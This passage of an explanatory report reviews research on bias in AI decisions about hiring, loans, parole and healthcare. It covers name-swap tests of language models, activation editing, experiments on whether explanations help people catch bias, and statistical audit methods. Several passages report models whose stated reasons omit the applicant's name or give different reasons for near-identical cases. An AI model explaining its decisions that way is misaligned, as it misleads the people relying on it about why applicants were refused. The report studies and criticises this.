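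These results are encouraging, but the prompts were plain, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias until they added realistic details. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the wording of a job advert could reverse a racial gap. The models favoured applicants who were not white when the advert used inclusive language, and disadvantaged them when it used language about cultural fit. All three teams collected answers or scores without explanations, so their results do not show whether these newer models would mention a name that had influenced their decisions.

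Whether a study finds bias also depends on which cue signals the group and what the model is asked. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias. Keita and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions with the same work history. Male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, although similar models tend to favour women when asked whom to interview. Part of the salary gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

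### Asking for reasons can change the decision

Making a model reason before it decides can make its decisions less fair. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) switched the reasoning of three mid-sized models on and off while the models predicted income, reoffending and credit default. Each pair of records differed only in sex or race. Without reasoning, the two records got different answers in 688 of 41,404 pairs (1.7%). With reasoning, they did in 3,576 (8.6%). Reasoning removed 620 of the original differences and created 3,508 new ones.

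The differences between groups' overall rates barely changed, rising in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset and falling in four. Many of the new differences must therefore have cancelled out, but that would not help a person whose own answer depended on sex. Pan and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at ten points and asked the model for an immediate answer each time. The gap within pairs grew as the reasoning went on. In one pair the reasoning contained openly gendered arguments, so reading it sometimes reveals bias.

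Other results are mixed. In Karvonen and Marks's study, reasoning removed the gap that Meta's description had caused, but the gap returned when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking 18 models for a rationale lowered bias in some and raised it in others. Testing a system without asking for reasons therefore doesn't reliably show how biased it will be when it has to give them.

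### Reading and editing the model's internal state

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations instead of the text it writes. A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for applications that differ only in the stated group to find where that information begins to affect the decision.

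Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, used this approach to investigate differences in how 29 models selected candidates across 177 occupations. After post-training, which adapts a model to human preferences, models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often. The effects were much smaller in versions from before post-training.

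In one model, Olmo-3-32B, the changes from post-training were close to zero in the early layers. In the deeper layers, they pushed towards hiring women and Black candidates and against hiring disabled candidates. Olmo's training data is public, and its safety examples contained less material about the equal standing of disabled people than about that of women or Black people. This fits the pattern but does not prove that the data caused it.

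Karvonen and Marks went further and edited the activations. Their method has four steps, which they applied at every layer:

1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to get a direction u that represents the difference.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
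4. While the model assesses a real application, move each activation v to that midpoint along u and leave the rest of v unchanged.

For a single attribute, the last step is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If texts about men average 3 along this direction and texts about women average −1, the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.6 moves to 1, and so does one at −0.4, so the model can no longer distinguish the two along that direction.

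The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. When the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. An edit derived from other texts that signalled race, rather than from college affiliations, shrank this gap too. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, which the written reasons could not have established.

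The researchers measured the cost with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Points lost through the edit | MMLU score before it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | 73.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | 77.29% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | 75.67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 79.92% |

In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that set the position along u to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the method needs checking on each model.

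The edit also requires access to the model's activations, which a deployer who rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Karvonen and Marks tested for bias only between Black and white applicants and between men and women. Because the edit targets the model's representation of sex, it might not remove bias that arises through a proxy.

### What a deployer can infer from a stated reason

Suppose a bank's language model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would have been approved under a different name. If the model's reasons never mention names, the chance that any given refusal depended on one is still 5% after the bank reads them. If the model cited the name in 20 of those 50 cases and in no others, 980 refusals would have reasons that did not mention it, and 30 of those, or 3.1%, would still have depended on the name. Reasons that omit the name are reassuring only to the extent that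 the model tends to cite it when it matters, which never happened in Karvonen and Marks's 63 cases.

Stated reasons can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict how it will answer related questions. The explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Both findings can be true, because an explanation may describe how a model weighs income or experience but omit the effect of a name. A loan officer can also check a stated reason against the file, and may find that the model overlooked a payment or misread a date.

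A stated reason that mentions race or sex deserves investigation, but it doesn't prove that the decision was biased. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and only a comparison of decisions could show whether that was true.

Comparing a model's explanations for two nearly identical cases can reveal more than reading one explanation alone. Arcuschin and colleagues give the example of two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation would look sensible to a loan officer who saw only one of them.

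## Do explanations help people notice and correct bias?

Someone who reads an explanation of a biased model may notice the bias, judge the model less fair or make fairer decisions, but none of these guarantees the others. A loan officer can see that a model penalizes women and still follow it, or distrust it and override it in the wrong cases. Applicants benefit only from fairer decisions, but Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that earlier research had mostly asked people how fair a system seemed.

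### Loan decisions with a biased model

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested all three effects for both direct and indirect bias. They analysed answers from 350 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model's predictions.

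The applications came from real loans on the lending site Prosper, with one invented detail added. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The researchers had made women less likely to repay in the training data, so the models learned to predict repayment less often for women. In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 (40% ÷ 60%).

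A bar chart also showed 206 of the participants how far each input pushed the prediction towards repayment or lateness. The charts used the weights of a simple model, so they did not have the technical faults of many post-hoc explanations.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the four-fifths threshold. Some participants who saw universities also received a chart showing which ones were associated with women, while the rest received only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

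The table shows changes in participants' agreement that the model was fair across genders, rated on a five-point scale, and in the selection-rate ratio of their own decisions. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Comparison | Bias | Fairness rating | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none | Direct | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Explanations against none | Indirect | +0.11 | −0.10* |
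| After stating the bias, no explanations | Direct | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| After stating the bias, no explanations | Indirect | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| After stating the bias and the proxy, no explanations | Indirect | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| After stating the bias, with explanations | Direct | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| After stating the bias, with explanations | Indirect | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| After stating the bias and the proxy, with explanations | Indirect | −0.66* | +0.16* |

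The explanations helped participants notice direct bias but not indirect bias. Participants who saw gender in the chart rated the model as much less fair, while those who saw university did not. In both cases, though, the explanations made participants' decisions less fair. Their acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points when the chart included gender and by 7 points when it included university, while their acceptance rate for men did not change significantly.

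Participants' written comments help explain this. Many who saw gender in the chart wrote that they had tried to ignore it. Those who mentioned it when judging a woman tended to predict repayment or stay neutral, but these cases were too few to outweigh the rest. Participants who saw universities in the chart often came to weigh them as the model did. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

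The researchers counted neutral answers as agreement with the model, so they counted participants who noticed the bias but hesitated as having followed the model. Participants' decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition. Explanations therefore led people to correct less of the model's bias, but did not make them more biased than the model.

Explanations made the acceptance rates less equal but raised accuracy by 4 points for direct bias and 2 points for indirect bias. Accuracy rose because the researchers had built the difference between men and women into the outcomes, so a participant who followed the model was relying on a real pattern in this data.

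### Telling people about the bias

Telling participants about the model's bias without an explanation had no significant effect on any of the main measures. Adding the chart of universities made participants rate the model as less fair, but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. They knew that the model treated women worse overall, but could not see how much an applicant's university had affected her prediction.

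Participants who had both the explanations and the statement of bias did better. For indirect bias, the ratio rose by 0.10 and the acceptance rate for women by 7 percentage points after the researchers stated the bias. When they also identified the women's colleges, the increases were 0.16 and 10 points. The acceptance rate for men hardly changed. For direct bias, the acceptance rate for women rose by 8 points, but the rise in the ratio was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

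The disclosures mostly undid the harm that the explanations had done. When Goyal and colleagues compared participants who had explanations and full disclosure with participants who had neither, the ratio differed by only 0.03 for indirect bias. For direct bias, explanations and a statement of the bias together changed the ratio by 0.01. Neither difference was significant.

Even the size of that improvement is uncertain. Every participant learned of the bias after the first set of ten applicants, so there was no comparison group that continued without being told. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first set.

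### Different explanations for the same recommendations

Schoeffer and colleagues kept the recommendations the same and changed only the reasons people saw. They recruited 600 people through Prolific to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters automate a similar task when they search for candidates. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

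The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The two models agreed on each of the 14 biographies. They got six wrong, all in line with stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group of participants saw no explanation. A second group saw the most influential words from the job-relevant model, and a third saw those from the gender model, in both cases highlighted by LIME.

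Neither explanations that showed gendered words nor those that showed job-related words made people more accurate, Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*. Participants who saw gendered words rated the model as less fair than those who saw job-related words did, and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often. But they were no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, because they labelled more women as professors whether or not the women were professors.

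This made the errors more equal between men and women without reducing them. Suppose people mislabel 50% of women professors and 10% of men professors as teachers, and mislabel 10% of women teachers and 50% of men teachers as professors. If overriding more often changes these rates to 40%, 20%, 20% and 40%, in the same order, both gender gaps fall from 40 points to 20. If the four groups are the same size, the total mistakes stay the same.

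Job-related words had the opposite effect. Participants accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gaps in error rates grew. The explanation made one model look more respectable, but that model was no safer to follow, because both made identical mistakes.

In the first result, explanations narrowed the gender gap only because the model's errors happened to follow the stereotype that participants were trying to counter, so the result does not prove that explanations correct bias. If a model used gender to correct unfair data, people might override it for the same reason and restore the original bias.

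### When people judge a system fair

People object most readily to a model that visibly uses a protected attribute. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which this aversion weakened or reversed once people learned more. Some participants changed their minds when researchers explained that hiding the attribute could harm a disadvantaged group. In other studies, people were more willing to accept the attribute when told that using it made the model more accurate or equalised its errors.

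The form of the explanation affects judgements too. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues, as summarised by Goyal and colleagues, found that explanations of individual cases, such as the outcomes of similar people, helped participants spot differences in fairness between cases. Explanations of how the model used its inputs made participants more confident that they understood the model and led them to judge it fairer. Reuben Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation and found that none was clearly best.

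Even people who have the relevant statistics may not agree that an unequal result is unfair. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction models, giving them accuracy figures for two racial groups instead of explanations of individual predictions. Participants preferred a combined model with equal accuracy for both groups when separate models for each group were equally accurate, or when they had no figures for the separate models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often considered it fairer for the combined model to keep that difference.

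The sample came largely from a university's computing department, student residences and data science groups, so it may not represent affected people. Even so, a lender that tells its staff about a gap in approval rates should expect some of them to decide the gap is justified, particularly if they don't know its cause.

### Hiring with a biased assistant

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people follow biased recommendations without an explanation or a warning. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios across 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Four candidates were suitable, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and cultural organisations signalled race.

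The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its bias. Participants chose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time, both without recommendations and with balanced ones. When about 74% of the recommendations favoured white candidates, participants favoured them 75% of the time. That figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates who were not white.

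In HR Dive's report, Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases", but for high-status jobs participants mostly accepted obvious bias too. When the AI recommended every suitable white candidate and nobody else, they departed from its preference only about a tenth of the time.

A low opinion of the AI did not protect people much from its influence either. Among people who called its recommendations poor, recommendations favouring non-white candidates still reduced the chance of a mostly white selection for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the wider pattern that people's opinions of a system poorly predict whether they follow it.

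The study's design gave participants little reason to resist the AI's recommendations. The four suitable candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, and using it to break a tie may have seemed sensible. Real recruiters would also face consequences for their choices. But bias can go unnoticed when candidates are this similar, and always breaking ties in favor of the same group still produces unequal results.

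The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how biased AI recommendations affect people who make hiring decisions. No participants received explanations, so the experiment does not show whether explanations would have helped. It did test a form of bias training. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Wilson and colleagues report that this could raise the selection of candidates who defied stereotypes by 13%. This is weak evidence for the training, because the overall interaction between test timing and job status was significant but none of the individual comparisons was.

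Evidence from medicine also gives little reason to expect much from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions that influenced the AI, but this further gain was not significant. The experiment suggests that specialists can benefit from a prediction without gaining much from its explanation, though it did not test a biased model. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the hiring researchers connect their results to similar findings in medical diagnosis.

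### A reported success in parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They showed people how biased a model was by ethnicity, rather than explaining why it made a recommendation. The participants were 48 Americans without professional expertise, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

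Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes, so that every group had the same histories and rate of reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias. The order of these conditions varied between participants.

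The chart purported to show the direction and size of the AI's overall bias and how much each input contributed to it. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers rather than a real model, with half showing low bias and half showing high bias, and spread correct and incorrect recommendations evenly across the groups. A chart therefore could not help anyone identify a wrong recommendation. The experiment tested how people respond to an apparent warning of bias, not how they respond to an accurate account of a real model.

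For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between the percentages of Black and white candidates denied parole. They then averaged the sizes of these gaps, ignoring direction so that opposite biases would not cancel out. The average was 27.1 percentage points when people decided alone, 18.8 with recommendations, and 14.4 with both recommendations and the charts. The researchers concluded that the charts made people fairer.

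The number of decisions could produce almost the same pattern by itself. A gap that ignores direction can never be negative, so random variation always pushes its average above zero, and does so more when there are fewer decisions. Suppose someone flips a fair coin for every candidate. With only one Black and one white candidate, the gap would be either 0 or 100 points, with an average of 50. With m candidates of each race, the average gap is

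E|X − Y| ÷ m = C(2m, m) ÷ 4ᵐ

Here X and Y are the numbers of Black and white candidates denied parole, E means the average over many repetitions, and C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from 2m. The formula works because X plus the number of white candidates granted parole is the number of heads in 2m coin flips, and X − Y is that number minus m. With four candidates of each race, C(8, 4) = 70 and 4⁴ = 256, so the average gap is 70 ÷ 256 = 27.3%.

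| Condition | Decisions per race | Coin-flip gap | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| With recommendations | 8 | 19.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 16 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 11.7 |

People who treated both races identically and ignored the charts could have produced nearly the whole reported decline. The gaps between men and women decline in the same way and are slightly smaller than the coin-flip values. This is possible because people who weigh the facts of each case consistently vary less than coin flips do.

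The decline is not good evidence that the charts reduced bias. Changing the order of the conditions does not solve the problem, because the condition with the charts always had the most decisions. The charts may still have had an effect, since participants were not deciding purely at random and a real change could be mixed in with the random variation.

Daish and colleagues considered this possibility. They state that they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment and found the variability from having 8, 16 and 32 decisions to be "non-significant". They give no figures from the simulation, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They could settle the matter with their existing data by drawing eight decisions from each condition for every participant, balanced in the same way, and comparing the resulting gaps.

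They also report that participants' denials became more accurate. When participants decided alone, an average of 45.3% of the candidates they denied parole had gone on to reoffend, compared with 62.8% when they had the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all conditions. The 45.3% average is hard to reconcile with that accuracy, because half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone whose denials are wrong more often than right must be less than 50% accurate overall. A few participants who denied almost nobody may have pulled down the average, which is more likely with 8 decisions than with 32.

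Participants identified the amount of bias in the chart correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system less usable with the charts (65 out of 100) than with recommendations alone (73). Their agreement with the AI fell from 58.9% to 56.6%, which was not significant.

### Why explanations can strengthen bias

An explanation can make a recommendation feel justified without helping anyone check it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their participants used explanations to rationalise the model's predictions. After learning of the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the AI produced similar levels of trust to real ones.

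Greater accuracy can hide this over-reliance. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and an AI is right 90% of the time. If an explanation persuades the person to follow every recommendation, accuracy rises to 90%, but nobody catches the AI's errors in the other 10% of cases. If most of those errors harm one group, human review no longer protects that group from them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that many studies have found explanations make people worse at knowing when to rely on an AI.

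Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin studied bidding for rental housing. Explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after the researchers took away the model's predictions and explanations. Removing a biased tool may therefore not immediately restore its users' earlier judgement.

Over-reliance is not inevitable. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception. Wilson and colleagues cite research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that explanations are more valuable when a task is difficult. These results suggest that explanations do not always harm decisions, but detecting a lie is different from recognising that a plausible reason disadvantages one group.

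Recognising a proxy requires knowledge that the explanation does not supply. In the loan experiment, one participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating. Even after the researchers identified the women's colleges, some participants struggled to remember which they were. People who generally trusted AI were less likely to notice indirect bias, but trust did not significantly affect whether they noticed direct bias.

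### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer looking for direct bias can use an explanation that names the protected attribute. For indirect bias, the most useful information in these experiments was the size of the difference between groups, which feature was the proxy, and how it affected the case at hand. A loan officer at the hypothetical lender would need to know that women's approval rate is two-thirds of men's, that career gaps are four times as common among women, and that a career gap is the reason for this refusal.

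Even then, the officer may not know what to do. In the loan experiment, accepting one more of the five women would have equalised the acceptance rates in a set of ten applicants. But participants saw the applicants one at a time, and the disclosures did not show which woman's prediction to reverse. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it hard to choose the most deserving applicant. Reviewers would have a better basis for an override if they could compare similar cases or see how people with the same proxy repaid their loans.

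The researchers obtained the most helpful information by comparing acceptance rates and counting which universities women attended, not by explaining individual predictions. An organisation that can give its staff this information as a warning already knows enough to look for a fix in the model itself. Goyal and colleagues point out that fixing the model is not always possible, for example when a deployer rents a model it cannot change.

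## Which tests find bias that explanations miss?

An outcome test compares decisions or errors between groups without looking inside the model. A spreadsheet listing each applicant's sex and the decision is enough to show that the hypothetical lender approves 48% of women and 72% of men. Sex does not appear in most explanations of the same model. The spreadsheet does not show whether the gap is fair, but other tests can help determine this if the auditor has more data.

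### Selection rates and chance

The simplest test compares the rate of favourable decisions across groups. It needs only the decisions and each person's group, and it detects both direct and indirect bias. It doesn't show whether a gap is justified. It also leaves out people who never applied, so an employer whose advert puts off older workers can still have equal selection rates by age.

A small sample can produce a large gap by luck. Suppose the lender had only 50 applicants and approved 12 of 25 women and 18 of 25 men, which are again 48% and 72%. With an overall approval rate of 60%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is

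√[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/25 + 1/25)] = 0.139

The gap of 0.24 is 1.7 standard errors. Auditors usually look for at least 1.96, which chance alone reaches one time in twenty, so this gap could be due to chance. With 500 women and 500 men, the same gap would be 7.7 standard errors, and chance would not be a plausible explanation.

An auditor can work out beforehand how many people a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at that level, the number in each group is about

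n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to the 80% chance. The table applies this to three pairs of rates with a selection-rate ratio of exactly four-fifths.

| Selection rates | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 48% | 0.80 | about 270 |
| 20% and 16% | 0.80 | about 1,400 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,700 |

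A bank that approves most applicants can run a useful test on a few hundred of them, but an employer that hires one applicant in twenty needs more than 13,000. Sample size becomes a bigger problem when auditors divide people by sex, race and age together, because each group is smaller. Ferrara found that standard measures often flag gaps that are only noise in these small groups, and that fixed thresholds miss significant gaps in larger ones. In his alternative, the statistical method depends on the group's size, and the results include the smallest gap that the test could detect in a group of that size. Including that figure is more informative than reporting only a pass, because finding no gap among 40 people is very weak evidence that none exists.

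Auditors may also want to know whether a difference between groups remains among people with similar qualifications. For rankings whose scoring formula is secret, Ferrara proposes removing from both the ranking and the protected attribute whatever the recorded qualifications explain, then testing whether the remainders are associated. The result depends on what the auditor counts as a qualification. If the auditor of the lender counts career gaps, the test finds no remaining association, because career gaps account for the whole difference.

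### Error rates and calibration

Comparing error rates can reveal bias even when selection rates are equal. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, and 54 of those approved in each group repay. If 80 of the women and 60 of the men would repay if approved, the lender has turned away 26 of the 80 creditworthy women (33%) and 6 of the 60 creditworthy men (10%).

The test requires the true outcome for everyone, but refused applicants leave no repayment records. A lender can create some by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, though some of them will default. If the recorded outcomes are skewed, the error rates will be skewed too. Arrest records, for example, are skewed if police patrol some districts more heavily than others.

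A calibration test checks whether a score means the same thing for each group. The auditor sorts people into bands by score and compares the groups' outcomes within each band. If 85% of women with scores near 0.7 repay and 70% of men do, the model underrates women. The auditor needs outcome data and enough people from both groups in every band.

In the best-known dispute over a court tool, two tests for bias produced different results for COMPAS. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) examined Florida defendants who had not reoffended within two years, and found that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants. The tool's owner, then called Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can hold because the groups had different recorded reoffending rates. An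 auditor therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more in each case.

Calibration is the easier of the two tests for a carelessly built model to pass. In one version of the loan example, 100 mothers with career gaps default at 10% and another 100 women with gaps default at 30%. A repayment score of 80% for all 200 is correct on average and would pass a calibration test, but it underrates every mother, since the mothers repay at 90%.

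### Paired tests

A paired test changes one attribute in many files and counts how many decisions change in each direction, as in the name-swap experiments on language models.

The most direct test for direct bias compares the model's decisions on two versions of an application that differ only in the applicant's group. Because the qualifications are the same in both, they cannot account for a difference in the decisions. The test requires access to the model, or at least the ability to submit applications, but not repayment records or information about real applicants' groups.

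The test misses bias from any input the auditor leaves unchanged, so an auditor who changed only the recorded sex would clear the lender. Changing the right proxy shows only that it affects the decision. To find out how many women the proxy affects, the auditor has to go back to the applicants' records.

### A wrong target: health cost and health need

All of these tests can miss a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case. US hospitals used commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as more nursing time. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

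The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

The model's scores were well calibrated for cost, which was its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. A check of selection rates would have been even more reassuring, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The software therefore selected them at roughly one and a half times the rate of white patients.

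The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that the Black patients were sicker. In a simulation, the researchers gave places held by healthier white patients to sicker Black patients below the threshold until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

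The reason was that spending did not match need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. A model trained on cost data therefore treated lower spending as a sign of better health.

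An accurate explanation would probably not have revealed any of this. It might have listed earlier bills, diagnoses and prescriptions as the main reasons for a patient's score, all of which look sensible in a tool for finding sick people.

For this kind of test, an auditor needs a second measure of what the organisation really wants, ideally one without the target's faults. The hospital had medical records, and an employer might have sales figures or customer complaints. The second measure can also be wrong. Medical records include only diagnosed conditions, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true difference in health may be larger than one condition.

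### Testing without data on protected attributes

Every test here except paired tests requires the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, and many deployers have never asked people for that information. EU data protection law also treats some of this information, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are outside those categories, so a bank in the EU can test for a gender gap much more easily than for an ethnic one.

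The EU's AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, who must look for and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, widened that exception. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), harmful bias can also result from what deployers do, and can arise in systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

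The new Article 4a, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), therefore covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The law firm Cooley notes that legislators restored the word "strictly" after the European Commission had proposed a looser test. Six conditions apply, on top of ordinary data protection law:

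- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
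- Its records state why it strictly needed such data and why other data would not have worked.

Some of these conditions make auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents a bank from giving an independent auditor data on each customer's ethnicity, though it could share totals by group. Deleting the data protects customers, but a bank that retrains its model a year later may have to collect it again. Deletion also conflicts with Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to keep the records an investigator would need.

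The article also states that the wider permission "does not create any obligation" to test. A deployer that would rather not know about a gap can choose not to collect the data. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to examine their data for bias, but for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, that duty now starts on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Regulators and lenders have therefore inferred it from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname in the census and adjusts it for the neighbourhood:

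P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80%.

An auditor who has to estimate applicants' race can count everyone whose probability of being Black is above a cut-off as Black, or can weight each applicant by that probability, so that someone with an 80% chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) tested both approaches in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, using location to infer race in mortgage data that also recorded applicants' actual race. Using a cut-off generally overstated the gap in approval rates between groups, and the size of the error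 varied greatly with the cut-off chosen. One likely reason is that the people classed as Black live mostly in heavily Black areas, where approval rates may be lower for everybody.

Fractional counting tended to understate the gap. Suppose 100 applicants have that surname and live in that area, and 80 are Black and 20 are white. If a lender approves 40 of the Black applicants and 16 of the white ones, the true approval rates are 50% and 80%. But the method counts every applicant as 0.8 Black and 0.2 white, so it calculates a rate of 56% for both groups.

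Regulators can still use inference to decide which lenders to look at first. But it is too crude to show whether a particular person suffered discrimination, and surnames and addresses reveal little about disability. In the EU, inferred ethnicity is likely to count as special-category data too, so inferring it would not avoid the conditions in Article 4a.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

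New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was an early attempt to make selection-rate tests routine. It requires employers to have an independent auditor test their automated hiring tools every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates or, for tools that score candidates, the rates at which candidates score above the median. These comparisons are made by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's guidance bars auditors from inferring candidates' race or sex.

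The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability. It also does not require auditors to compare error rates, check calibration or question whether the tool predicts the right outcome. A tool could pass every comparison and still have the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

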